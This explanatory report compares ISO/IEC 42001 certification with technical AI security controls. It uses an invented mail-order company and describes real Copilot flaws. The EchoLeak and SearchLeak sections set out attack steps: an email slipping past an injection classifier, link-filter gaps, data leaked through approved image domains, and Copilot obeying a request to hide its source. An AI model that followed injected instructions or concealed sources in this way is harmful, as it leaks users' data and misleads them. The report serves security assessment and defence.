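# Technical AI security controls and management-system standards: what a certificate proves and how deep controls should go

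## What is a management-system standard, and what is a technical control?

A management-system standard is a set of requirements for how an organisation runs some part of its work. ISO 9001 covers quality, ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers artificial intelligence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes all three, the last two jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). An organisation that meets the requirements can have an outside body confirm this and issue a certificate. Many do so to reassure customers, and ISO notes that in some industries certification is a legal or contractual requirement.

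A technical control is a measure inside a system or its infrastructure that prevents, limits or detects an attack. Examples are a login check and a rule that makes a payment program refuse any sum over £200. Management and technical controls overlap in practice, because someone has to decide that the payment program needs a limit, set the figure and notice when the limit stops working. But a company with an orderly process for setting limits can still ship a program whose limit fails, and a careful engineer can build a sound limit at a company with no such process.

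### An invented company and the attacks it faces

Kestle is an invented mail-order company that sells kitchen equipment and employs about 300 people. Its staff use an AI assistant built on a language model, a program that produces text after being trained on a very large amount of it. Kestle rents the model from an outside provider, which runs it. When an employee asks a question, Kestle's own software searches the company's documents and that employee's email, then sends the question and the most relevant passages to the model, which writes the answer. Kestle's instructions, the employee's question and a paragraph from a customer's email all reach the model through the same channel, as one continuous text.

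After a year, Kestle connects the assistant to two tools, one that sends messages and one that issues refunds. The assistant is now an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools.

The shared channel makes prompt injection possible, an attack in which someone places instructions in text that a language model reads so that the model follows them. A Kestle customer could end a complaint with a line telling any AI system that reads the email to approve a full refund. The line might spoil an answer while the assistant only answers questions, but it might cost Kestle money once the assistant can issue refunds.

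Data poisoning means corrupting data that a model learns from or relies on, in order to change how the model behaves. Kestle trains no model today, but if it later tuned one on old customer emails, anyone could have poisoned the training data by sending Kestle enough doctored emails.

Model theft means copying a model without permission. The thief either takes the file of numerical weights that make up the model, or sends the model many queries and trains an imitation on the replies. For Kestle, this is mostly the provider's concern.

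Tampering with third-party models or code happens before they reach the organisation that uses them. An attacker might publish a free model with a hidden behaviour, or insert malicious code into a software library update. The search software around Kestle's assistant uses dozens of libraries, and few people at the company could name them.

### Plan, do, check, correct

A management system consists of the policies, roles, risk processes, reviews and corrections by which an organisation runs an activity. ISO (2023) describes the method of ISO/IEC 42001 as "Plan-Do-Check-Act", a loop in which the organisation decides what to do, does it, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. Clauses 4 to 10 set out this loop. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024) reprints the text unchanged, so readers can easily follow the wording clause by clause there.

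Clauses 4 to 6 cover planning. Under clause 4, Kestle works out its role (it uses and assembles AI systems but trains no models), identifies who has a stake in those systems, and sets the scope of its management system. Under clause 5, its top management issues an AI policy and assigns responsibility for it to named roles. Under clause 6, Kestle sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, identifies what could go wrong, estimates the consequences for itself, for individuals and for society, and judges the likelihood where it can. It then chooses how to treat each risk, and management approves the plan and accepts whatever risk remains. In a separate impact assessment, it considers how its AI systems could affect people, including through foreseeable misuse. Clause 7 covers the resources, competent staff and documents needed for this work.

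Clause 8 covers operation. Kestle puts its controls in place, monitors whether they work as intended, and repeats the risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever somebody proposes a significant change, such as giving the assistant a refund tool. Clause 9 covers checking, through measurement, internal audits and a review by top management. Clause 10 covers correction. When Kestle finds a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement, it has to deal with the consequences, find the cause, look for similar failures elsewhere and review whether the fix worked.

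ISO/IEC 42001 does require an organisation to check that its controls work, but under clause 9 the organisation decides what to measure and how, as long as the results are valid. Kestle could meet the clause by counting unusual refunds each month or by hiring a team to attack its system, and it would learn very different things from each.

Readers sometimes think the clauses require more than they do. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* (2025), the advisory firm BARR Advisory lists incident response among the requirements of clause 8, but clause 8 does not require it. The closest provisions are the duty to correct nonconformities in clause 10 and an optional control on telling users about incidents.

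### Annex A and the Statement of Applicability

That optional control is in Annex A, which lists 38 reference controls under nine headings, including AI policy, impact assessment, the AI life cycle, data, and relations with suppliers and customers. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), like many other sources, puts the number of control objectives at nine. Strictly there are ten, because the AI life cycle heading has two.

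ISO defines a control as any measure that maintains or modifies risk, which includes processes, policies and working practices as well as devices. The first control in Annex A is a written AI policy. Of the 38 controls, 25 require the organisation, at least in part, to document something, such as its data sources, design, deployment plan or testing criteria. The control on event logs comes closest to a technical measure, because it requires the organisation to keep logs at least while the system is in use. None of the 38 controls refers to a particular attack.

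Annex B, the guidance on how to carry out the controls, does mention attacks. Its examples of AI-specific threats are data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's responses. The list is open-ended but doesn't include prompt injection. Under the guidance on operating an AI system, the organisation "should" identify such threats. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Gap Analysis*, a plain-English summary for clients by the certification body ISOQAR, presents this as a duty to address them, so a reader who has only the summary will expect more work than this guidance describes.

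Organisations need not adopt all 38 controls. The procedure in clause 6.1.3 starts from the risks. Kestle determines which controls its risk treatment needs, compares them with Annex A to check that it has missed nothing, and adds any necessary controls that the annex lacks. It can design these extra controls itself or take them from a control catalogue, a published list of security controls or requirements such as OWASP's AISVS or the Cloud Security Alliance's AICM.

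The outcome is the Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls from the standard that the organisation applies, those it excludes, and why. Kestle might exclude the control on data for developing AI systems because it trains no model. An auditor could well dispute this exclusion, since Kestle's own staff built the document search. Kestle might also add a control, such as a ceiling on refunds. Two certified companies can therefore have quite different sets of controls, and their Statements of Applicability show the differences.

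### How ISO/IEC 27001 fits beside it

ISO/IEC 27001 is the older standard, first published in 2005, and its management system protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. The two standards have the same main clauses with the same numbers, and much of the text is identical, so a company that has one system can extend it to cover the other subject. The Bureau of Indian Standards' reprint, *IS/ISO/IEC 27001 : 2022* (2023), makes the differences easy to find.

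| | ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Security of information | Responsible development, provision and use of AI systems |
| Consequences to assess | Loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | Harm to the organisation, individuals and society |
| Annex A | 93 controls: 37 organisational, 8 people, 14 physical, 34 technological | 38 controls under nine headings |
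| Statement of Applicability | Necessary controls, reasons, and whether each is in place | Necessary controls and reasons |

The last row matters to anyone who asks to see the document. ISO/IEC 27001 requires the organisation to state whether it has implemented each necessary control. The matching clause of ISO/IEC 42001 does not, so a customer who wants to know should ask.

The ISO/IEC 27001 annex contains most of the familiar security measures. Its 34 technological controls include limits on privileged accounts, secure authentication, logging, monitoring for anomalous behaviour and security testing during development, and its organisational controls cover incident response at some length. An informative annex to ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that organisations also run an ISO/IEC 27001 system if they want to treat security as thoroughly as AI governance. But the ISO/IEC 27001 controls are worded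 generally. For example, an organisation must implement secure authentication "technologies and procedures", but it decides which ones to use and which attackers they should withstand.

Holding one certificate does not bring the other, and the scope of each needs checking. BSI, the British certification body, tells clients in *ISO/IEC 27001 certified?* that their ISO/IEC 27001 scope does not automatically extend to AI. BSI sells certification to both standards, so it has a reason to press the point, but the point is sound. Kestle's security certificate might cover the customer database and the warehouse system but not the assistant.

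### Who certifies, and who checks the certifier

Certification involves three parties. The organisation builds and runs the management system. A certification body audits it and gives written assurance that it meets the standard. An accreditation body examines the certification body and formally recognises that it works according to international rules. ISO writes the standards but does not certify anyone, so it is incorrect for a company to describe itself as "certified by ISO".

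BSI, for example, is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by UKAS in the United Kingdom, RvA in the Netherlands and ANAB in the United States. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems. ISO (2025) reasons that their auditors need specialised knowledge of matters such as data quality.

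According to ISO's *how to become a certification body*, accreditation is voluntary, and certification bodies that seek it usually go to the national accreditation body of the country in which they issue the certificate. ISO adds that the lack of accreditation does not by itself make a certifier disreputable. It does mean that no independent body has confirmed the certifier's competence, and a buyer can look up whether a certifier is accredited. Global ACI sits above the national bodies. It replaced the two older international accreditation associations on 1 January 2026, according to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*.

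An attestation is any formal statement that an organisation meets certain requirements, whether made by the organisation itself or by an outside party. Certification is one kind of attestation. A supplier's letter declaring that it "aligns with ISO/IEC 42001" is another, but the supplier can issue it without any outside review.

### Three statements about the same refund tool

ISO uses "control" broadly, while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes *technical controls*. Its glossary defines these as safeguards that the system itself carries out, mainly through mechanisms in its hardware, software or firmware. A rule that staff must check refunds over £200 is a control in ISO's sense. A refund tool that blocks payments over £200 until a second person approves them is also a technical control, and it works even if staff forget the rule.

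The distance between management and mechanism shows up in the sentences people write about them. Suppose that Kestle's documents contain these three:

- "We govern access to AI tools."
- "Agents have least privilege."
- "The refund tool rejects any call without a valid user token."

The opening sentence is a policy. ISO/IEC 42001 defines a policy as an organisation's intentions and direction, as formally expressed by its top management. An auditor can confirm that the sentence exists, that management approved it and that staff know of it, but nothing the refund tool does could show the sentence to be false.

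"Agents have least privilege" is a control objective, a result that Kestle wants its controls to achieve. Least privilege means that each person or program holds only the permissions its task needs. An engineer can check whether the statement is true by comparing the assistant's permissions with its job, but this takes judgement. Two competent reviewers might disagree about whether an assistant that handles complaints needs to read the whole mailbox or only the complaint.

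The sentence about the token is a testable requirement. A user token is a short-lived digital credential that shows which signed-in employee a request is made for. A tester calls the refund tool with no token, an expired token and a forged token, and checks whether the tool rejects each call. Anyone who repeats the test should get the same answer.

A precise requirement can be too narrow to meet its objective, though. Suppose that a signed-in employee asks the assistant to summarise a complaint, and the complaint contains an injected instruction to pay a refund. If the assistant calls the tool with that employee's valid token, the tool accepts the call. The requirement is met, but the attacker still gets the money. To meet the objective, Kestle needs further requirements, for instance that the tool pay only against an existing order and that a person confirm the amount. A list of passed tests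 is only as useful as the reasoning that connects the tests to the objective, and somebody has to do that reasoning for each system. Organising this work is one purpose of a management system.

### Strength and assurance

Control strength is how capable an attacker a technical control can withstand, and assurance is how good the evidence is that the control works. NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls, likewise separates the strength of the functions a control provides from the measure of confidence in them. One definition in NIST's glossary describes assurance as the grounds for confidence that the intended controls are effective in their application, which emphasizes the control as installed rather than as designed.

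Strength and assurance vary independently. Kestle's token check might use cryptography that no ordinary criminal could break, but if nobody has tested whether the live refund tool performs the check, it has high strength on paper and low assurance. One wrong setting could reduce its real strength to nothing. A filter that scans incoming email for known injection phrases can have high assurance and low strength. Kestle might test it every week and know that it stops attackers who copy a phrase from the internet but misses those who write their own. The filter may be worth keeping, as long as nobody mistakes extensive test results for strong protection.

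A control's depth is the combination of its strength and its assurance, and it always applies to one control on one system. The same token check with the same test record may be deep enough for a tool that looks up delivery dates but far too shallow for one that pays out money.

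## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate prove?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is good evidence that an organisation runs an AI management system and that the system met the standard when outside auditors examined it, within the scope named on the certificate. Anyone relying on the certificate therefore needs to know what the auditors examined. Suppose Kestle applies for certification a few months after connecting its assistant to the refund tool.

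### How the audit works

Kestle starts by writing down the scope. The standard lets each organisation set its own boundaries, so Kestle could cover all the AI it uses or only the assistant. A narrow scope is legitimate, but it can leave out important parts. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) tries out an audit method on an invented company, Meridian Robotics, whose scope was written to leave out the communication network of its robot fleet, although that network carries the robots' commands and stop messages.

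Kestle then completes its Statement of Applicability. According to a note in the final draft of the standard (ISO/IEC, 2023), this document has to reflect every risk the organisation has identified and the controls that address it. An auditor can therefore trace a risk to its control or question the reason for an exclusion. But this check starts from Kestle's own list of risks. If nobody at Kestle thought of prompt injection, the paperwork will look complete without a control for it, and only an auditor who knows about the attack will ask about it.

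The outside audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the policies and other documents and judges whether the management system, as designed, is ready for a full audit. Sigman (2025), who works for the certification body Schellman, puts this at one or two days in *ISO 42001*. Stage 2 takes about one to three weeks, depending on the scope. The auditor interviews staff, watches processes at work and collects evidence that Kestle does what its documents describe. Meridian's Statement of Applicability, for instance, lists some controls as implemented when no operating record supports them, and a real auditor should notice this in stage 2.

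Auditors cannot check everything in three weeks, so they work from samples. If Kestle changed its AI systems forty times last year, the auditor might read the records of five changes and talk to the people who made them. Five bad records would be strong evidence that Kestle does not follow its own procedure. Five good ones would be weaker evidence that it does, because no outsider has looked at the other thirty-five changes.

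The auditor records and grades each nonconformity. Suppose Kestle connected the refund tool without repeating its risk assessment. The auditor would probably grade a single lapse as minor, but the grade is likely to be major if Kestle never repeats its risk assessments. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a major nonconformity is one that affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. The grade matters to a buyer because the certifier must verify that the organisation has corrected any major nonconformity before issuing a certificate, but only needs to accept a plan for correcting a minor one. A newly certified organisation may therefore still have known minor faults that it has not fixed.

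The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return about 12 and 24 months after issue for shorter surveillance audits, which according to Sigman concentrate on clauses 8 to 10 and a sample of the Annex A controls. A full recertification audit then begins a new cycle. The rules for certifiers also provide for special audits between these dates, and for suspending, withdrawing or narrowing the scope of a certificate. Still, if Kestle adds a new payment tool in month 14, the next scheduled audit is ten months away, and its sample may not cover the tool.

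### One control under audit: event logging

The control on event logs (A.6.2.8) is the most technical in Annex A, so it is a fair test of what an audit can and cannot find. It requires Kestle to keep logs while an AI system is in use and lets Kestle decide which other phases of the system's life to log. The guidance in Annex B suggests recording details such as the date and time of each use, the data the system worked on, and outputs outside the intended range.

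The standard does not prescribe the evidence that an auditor should collect, so requests will vary. At Kestle, a careful auditor might ask for:

- the entry in the Statement of Applicability and the written decision on when logging is switched on
- the logging settings of the live assistant
- the log entries for two or three dates that the auditor picks
- the retention period, and the list of people who can read the logs
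- some sign that a person looks at them, such as a ticket that someone raised after an odd entry.

Kestle could produce all of this and still have a log that is useless for investigating an attack. If the log held each employee's question and the assistant's answer, but not the passages that the search software fetched from customers' emails, an injected instruction would not appear in it, and an investigator would find a refund and an innocent question with nothing to connect them.

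Two simple tests would show whether Kestle has this problem. Kestle could plant a harmless instruction in a test complaint, let the assistant act on it, and ask a colleague who has only the log to work out where the refund came from. It could also check the log against one month of refunds in the payments ledger to see whether any are missing. A thorough auditor might ask for the ledger comparison, but the control doesn't require either test, and it doesn't require Kestle to protect the logs from alteration. The logging control in ISO/IEC 27001 requires the organisation to protect and analyse its logs, which is a practical reason to ask a supplier for both certificates.

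### What the standard does require

ISO/IEC 42001 affects the technology as well as the paperwork. Clause 8.3 requires Kestle to carry out its risk treatment plan and verify that the plan is effective. If a treatment does not work, Kestle has to review it and update the plan. Suppose the ceiling on refunds failed in March and staff noticed, but the plan still listed the ceiling as effective in September. An auditor who found this would have clear grounds for a nonconformity. Kestle could not avoid it through its Statement of Applicability, which can exclude Annex A controls but not clauses.

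The Annex A control on verification and validation (A.6.2.4) requires Kestle to define and document how it checks each AI system and what criteria it uses. The evidence an auditor can ask for depends on those criteria. The auditor can ask for trial results if Kestle has written that the assistant must refuse injected refund instructions in at least 99 of 100 trials, but for a staff survey if it has written only that staff should find the answers helpful.

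Under control A.6.2.6, the operation of an AI system should include, at a minimum, monitoring of the system and its performance, repairs, updates and support. Clause 8.1 requires Kestle to control any outside products and services that are relevant to its AI management system. Under two Annex A controls, Kestle should also settle who is responsible for what and have a process for checking that suppliers' services fit its own approach to responsible AI. These requirements matter for a company that rents its model, because the provider can replace the model with a new version overnight, and the new version may respond differently to injected instructions. An auditor can reasonably ask who at Kestle hears about such a change and who repeats the tests.

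### What the certificate leaves open

None of these requirements sets a level of security that the assistant must reach. Surve and colleagues write that an audit against ISO/IEC 42001 determines whether the management system meets the requirements, and does not validate the technical safety or security of the systems under it. ISO/IEC also notes in its definition of a control that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". A certified company can therefore still suffer a security incident without anyone having broken the certification rules.

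Documents can look sound while the system behind them is weak, as a small experiment shows. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt the model behind an art installation that reads visitors' facial expressions and assessed it against a catalogue of AI quality criteria from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. On paper, the model sorted faces into four emotions with about 54% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

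When the researchers tested the model directly, its average confidence in its answers was about 27%. Its entropy, which rises as a model spreads its probability more evenly over the options, was 1.38, close to the four-option maximum of about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4). The model was spreading its probability almost evenly over all four emotions, so a user could not tell a reliable answer from a doubtful one by its scores. The accuracy figure in the documents was correct but did not reveal the problem. After the researchers rebuilt the model and its training data, confidence rose to 78.7% and accuracy to 68%.

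In this assessment, developers checked their own small model for reliability and fairness. They did not use ISO/IEC 42001, and nobody attacked the model. But the same problem would arise in a management audit, because an auditor who reads a correct figure in a test report has no reason to suspect that the test left something out.

### CEDAR-42001: conforming and still weak

Surve and colleagues tried to measure the difference between meeting a requirement and meeting it well. They broke clauses 4 to 10 of the standard into 159 audit questions and wrote documents for Meridian, their invented firm, which develops and operates a fleet of autonomous mobile robots that move goods around a site. They deliberately included strengths, such as an independent emergency stop, and weaknesses, such as no monitoring of how the AI models perform in service.

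An assessor answered each question from the documents and judged how well the evidence supported the answer. A program then sorted the answers using 26 fixed rules. Of the 159 rows, 143 (89.9%) conformed, 8 were minor nonconformities, 7 were major nonconformities, and 1 conformed but had room for improvement.

The assessor also scored every practice from 0 to 4 on traceability, operationalisation (whether people carry out the practice consistently), monitoring, improvement, and coordination across the parts of the system. Surve and colleagues rated a conforming row as "high assurance" if its mean score for monitoring, improvement and coordination reached 2.5. Only 49 of the 143 conforming rows (34.3%) did.

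That share depends heavily on the definition. The main definition leaves out traceability and operationalisation, which were Meridian's two best dimensions. A practice that scores 3 for traceability, 4 for operationalisation and 2 for each of the other three dimensions has a mean of 2.0 under that definition and falls short, but it would pass with a mean of 2.6 if all five counted. Surve and colleagues tested four other definitions, and the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%. Most conforming rows fell short under all of them, and the exercise can't establish much more than that.

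*CEDAR-42001* demonstrates a method and does not measure real firms. The researchers wrote Meridian's weaknesses into the documents themselves, one analyst derived the questions, and nobody has checked whether two assessors would score the same evidence alike. A company with seven major nonconformities would not get a certificate until it had corrected them, so the 34.3% does not describe even a hypothetical certified firm. In the study, "assurance" means how mature a practice looks in the audit record, so a low score indicates thin evidence of monitoring or improvement, and the control itself may still work well.

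The assessor assigned 127 of the 159 rows to governance and only 32 to a technical layer of the robots or to the people supervising them. Another analyst might divide the standard differently, but the proportion gives readers of certificates some idea of how auditors spend their time on clauses 4 to 10.

### Why it is not a route to presumed conformity with the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, and suppliers sometimes offer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that they have one.

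EU law can give a standard legal weight. The European Commission can ask the European standards bodies to write a harmonised standard and then publish a reference to it in the Official Journal of the EU. The standard has no special legal status until that reference appears. After that, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The law firm CMS stresses in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* that this presumption is rebuttable. Authorities can still ask questions, but the burden of proof shifts in the provider's favour.

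ISO/IEC 42001 has no such status under the Act. According to adamleonsmith's blog post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the final text of the law, and the European work went ahead without it. A comparison by BSI (2026) found no equivalent in ISO/IEC 42001 to the procedures that Article 17 requires for reporting serious incidents and communicating with authorities. Article 17 also requires verification of each AI system, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 has requirements for processes and controls that the organisation can select. BSI sells ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so it has little reason to exaggerate these gaps.

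The European bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote their own standard instead, EN 18286:2026, for quality management under the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, and the standard took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Many guides to the Act predate this and still describe the harmonised standards as pending, which is out of date for quality management.

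A provider that follows EN 18286 can now presume that it meets Article 17, which concerns the provider's organisation. It must show separately that its system meets the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements in Article 15. Like a provider with an ISO certificate, it therefore still needs evidence about each system. CEN-CENELEC describes EN 18286 as the first standard to support the Act and as part of a broader suite.

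The EU postponed the high-risk rules so that the standards could be ready. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. An assistant that answers questions and issues refunds is probably not on the list, but a tool that ranks job applicants would be. If Kestle built such a tool, the ISO certificate would help it organise the work but would not give it a presumption of conformity. Dhiman calls treating a voluntary certificate as proof of statutory compliance "a category error with liability consequences".

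### When the rules for certifiers arrived

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is only as reliable as the people who issued it are competent, and the rules on their competence came late. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that audit AI management systems, appeared about nineteen months after ISO/IEC 42001. It sets requirements for auditors' technical knowledge, audit length, sampling across several sites and the contents of the certificate. The dates below come from *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) by Tesseract Academy, a consultancy that sells reviews of AI assurance claims.

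| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001 |
| 24 September 2024 | The US accreditation body ANAB grants its first accreditation for the standard, to Schellman |
| December 2024 | The Dutch body RvA accredits BSI |
| 7 July 2025 | ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42006 |
| 17 November 2025 | BSI announces the first UKAS accreditation for the standard |
| 10 March 2026 | BSI announces accreditation by ANAB |

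Accreditation bodies that acted before July 2025 had to rely on earlier, more general rules. An auditor who met those rules could have known information security thoroughly and almost nothing about AI. The early certificates are not worthless, and Tesseract Academy does not suggest that anyone behaved improperly. But buyers will keep seeing them for a while, since a certificate from October 2024 remains valid until October 2027. Sigman recalls that one organisation even announced its certification before the final draft of the standard was officially out.

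Accreditation can also be hard to check. Tesseract Academy searched the public register of UKAS in August 2026, nine months after BSI's announcement, and found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001. The most likely explanation is a gap in the register, since UKAS can grant an accreditation even if its database has no label for it. A buyer who gets no result should ask the certifier for its accreditation schedule, which lists the standards it may certify against.

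### The crosswalk that never mentions Annex A

Many organisations already follow the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from NIST, and want to know how much of ISO/IEC 42001 it covers. NIST publishes a crosswalk, a table that matches each of the framework's 72 items to parts of the standard. Tesseract Academy counted 281 references in the table: 202 to the guidance in Annex B, 79 to clauses, and none to the controls in Annex A, although the Statement of Applicability is largely about Annex A. It also noted that the table uses the final draft of the standard, not the published edition.

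NIST's crosswalk supports this finding. It lists only clause numbers and Annex B headings, and its title refers to the final draft. The finding is less serious than it sounds, because Annex B follows the numbering of Annex A. For example, B.6.2.8 is the guidance for control A.6.2.8, and the final draft of the standard pairs control A.3.2 with guidance B.3.2. As Tesseract Academy acknowledges, a reader can get from one to the other by changing a letter.

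Individual rows of the table have more serious problems. Under Measure 2.7, the framework item on security, an organisation evaluates and documents the security and resilience of its AI systems. NIST matches this item to seven pieces of guidance, on subjects such as roles, objectives and design documents, but not to the guidance on testing (B.6.2.4) or event logs (B.6.2.8). An organisation that followed only this row would prepare for its audit by writing documents about security and would have no prompt to test anything.

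The table also contains errors. One row labels B.2.2, the guidance on AI policy, "Customers". Another labels B.3.2 "Management review inputs", which is the heading of clause 9.3.2. A person would probably notice the mismatch, but software that imports only the numbers would direct its user to the wrong section. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page marks a crosswalk to another draft ISO standard as superseded, but still offers this one without that label.

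### What a buyer should ask to see

Public information rarely shows what a supplier's management system is like, so a buyer has to ask the supplier. Surve and colleagues also tried to assess their 159 questions using the public record of the October 2023 Cruise accident, in which a driverless taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian. Although investigators had published several reports on the accident, the researchers could assess only 51 of the questions.

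Suppose Kestle is now the buyer, and the company it rents its language model from has sent a certificate. The first three items below follow the three requests that Tesseract Academy recommends making together. The others are based on the limits of the audit.

- **The certificate, with its number, dates and scope.** Kestle should check that the scope covers the service it rents. A certificate for the provider's internal use of AI would be genuine and beside the point.
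- **The certifier, its accreditation body, and the date of its accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001.** Accreditation for another standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001, does not carry over. If the certificate is older than the accreditation, Kestle should ask why.
- **The Statement of Applicability, or at least the list of excluded controls.** Kestle should also ask which of the listed controls are in operation, since the document may not show it.
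- **The date of the last surveillance audit and any open nonconformities.** The provider may treat the audit report as confidential, but it can usually describe what remains to be fixed and by when.
- **Test results for the service itself.** Kestle needs to know which version the testers attacked, which attacks they tried, who they were, what got through, and what the provider has changed since.
- **For a high-risk system in the EU, the declaration of conformity.** This is the legal document that the Act requires from the provider, and no ISO certificate replaces it.

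The provider may refuse to release a full test report, with some reason, since it could help an attacker. Kestle can settle for a summary that gives the version, the date, the testers and the number of unresolved findings. Kestle will also have to test its own refund tool, because the provider's results cover the model but not the software Kestle's staff wrote to turn its output into a payment.

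## Does certification mean better security?

A certificate can mislead a buyer in three ways. It can be accurate but irrelevant to the flaw an attacker finds, it can exclude the product that contains the flaw, or it can be unsound because the checking behind it was poor or never took place. Microsoft's Copilot assistant and the software package LiteLLM provide examples of all three. These examples are not evidence of how often certified organisations do better than others. Measuring that requires studies of many organisations, and most of those studies concern schemes older than ISO/IEC 42001.

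### Copilot's certificate and EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot does for large companies roughly what Kestle's assistant does for its staff, drawing on each employee's email, files and chats. On 25 March 2025 Microsoft announced that Copilot and its chat interface had achieved ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The certifier was Mastermind, which is accredited by the International Accreditation Service (Bell, 2025, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*).

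By then Microsoft had known for about two months that an outsider could steal data through Copilot. Researchers at the security firm Aim Security had reported the flaw in January and named it EchoLeak. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws.

The attacker only had to send one email to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot about an everyday subject, the search step could fetch that email along with the company's own documents, and the model followed the instructions in the email. It put the most sensitive information it had been given into the web address of an image. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, the request sent that information to the attacker. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim does not have to click on anything.

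Microsoft had anticipated this kind of attack. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the original disclosure, the attack gets past four safeguards:

- A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, was meant to catch emails containing injected instructions. The researchers worded their email as a request to its human reader and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let it through.
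- Copilot stripped links to outside websites from its answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing a link.
- The web page could load images only from an approved list of domains. One of these belonged to Microsoft Teams and would fetch any outside address on request, so it passed the data on.
- Copilot normally shows which sources it used. The email asked its reader not to refer to it, and Copilot complied.

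The repair took several months. The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months* reports a first fix in April and new problems in May. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) also dates the full fix to May. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Aim Security reports EchoLeak to Microsoft |
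| 25 March 2025 | Microsoft announces the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
| April 2025 | Microsoft makes a first fix |
| May 2025 | New problems appear, and Microsoft deploys the full fix |
| 11 June 2025 | Microsoft and Aim Security publish the flaw |
| March 2026 | Auditors return and report no nonconformities |
| 15 June 2026 | Varonis publishes SearchLeak, another Copilot flaw |

Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while NIST gave it 7.5, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The same record lists no known exploitation, and Microsoft says the flaw affected no customers.

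An auditor could have done the job properly and still recommended the certificate. Microsoft had recognised prompt injection as a risk, put safeguards in place, and set up a team that received and acted on reports from outsiders. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit looks for measures of this kind. Testers would have to check whether a filter catches every way of writing a link, which the standard does not address. Reddy and Gujral match the steps of the attack to controls in NIST SP 800-53, such as information flow enforcement and boundary protection. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 has no controls that specific.

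But the attack followed a familiar pattern. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, commented that he had already seen it in a dozen products. In his account, the problem arises whenever a system combines private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. An auditor who knew this could have asked when Microsoft last tested Copilot against such an attack. Bell's announcement does not mention EchoLeak, which was still confidential, and it is unclear whether the auditors knew about it. An open flaw would not necessarily have prevented certification, since the standard allows for faults and covers how organisations deal with them.

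Customers could do little about any of this. Ravia believes no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. A customer with its own certificate and an excellent management system was therefore just as exposed as a careless one, at least until Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers.

### SearchLeak, after a clean audit

The auditors reviewed Microsoft 365 Copilot again in March 2026 and recorded no nonconformities or suggestions for improvement, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. Microsoft calls this a recertification. Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* calls it a surveillance audit, which fits the three-year cycle better and would mean a smaller sample. Windows Report's headline, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes AI Security Audit Again With Zero Issues*, calls it a security audit, but the areas Help Net Security lists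 are governance, risk assessment, data management, transparency, human oversight and supplier management.

Three months later, *SearchLeak* (2026), by the security firm Varonis, described another way to steal data through Copilot, which needed one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contained text that Copilot's search page treated as an instruction, so Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and wrote what it found into the address of an image. Microsoft's safeguard made such output harmless only once the answer was complete, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived and had already requested the image. That request went to Bing, which was on the approved list, and Bing's servers fetched the attacker's address with the stolen data in it. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and has patched it.

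Varonis gives no date for its report to Microsoft, so SearchLeak may not have existed in its final form when the auditors visited. Its last step is more awkward for Microsoft, because EchoLeak had already got data out in 2025 through an approved Microsoft domain that would fetch outside addresses. SearchLeak did the same through Bing, which was already on the list of approved domains that Ravia published with EchoLeak.

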